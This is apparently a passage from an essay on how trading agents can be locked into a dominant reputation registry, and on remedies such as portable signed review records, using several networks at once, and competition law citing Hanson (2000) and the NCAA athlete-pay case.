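An open specification protects B from the people who write the standard, but not from a registry that holds the only record of B's trades. If a seller without a record loses four weeks of profit while it earns buyers' trust, moving costs B about 62 at the rates used earlier. The registry could overcharge B by nearly that much before B would leave. If B can take its record with it, moving costs close to nothing.

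A portable identity has to carry both good and bad reviews, or cheats will use it to start afresh. Buyers could sign and number each review, so that a new registry would detect if the fourth of twelve was missing. The agent also needs other registries to accept its record, and a dominant registry has a strong incentive to refuse records from its rivals.

Being able to use several networks at once would probably protect B more than being able to leave one, since B wouldn't have to persuade its customers to move. But an open specification can't stop a dominant network from forbidding B to use others.

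Competition law can keep an exchange layer from turning into an authority. In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, Hanson (2000) thinks Friedman and Caplan are right to doubt how much collusion private law would need, but that even a small chance of severe collusion is enough to put most people off private law. He therefore proposes letting private firms make and enforce law while a government protects the country from invasion and stops the firms from colluding. The NCAA's limits on paying college athletes are a precedent. They lasted for decades even though a rival association existed, and colleges could not pay players directly until 2025, after athletes had sued under competition law.

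For agents, such a law might bar a large registry or payment network from punishing members for using a rival, and require it to let departing members take their records with them. A regulator could enforce this without running the network, judging its disputes or telling any agent what to do.
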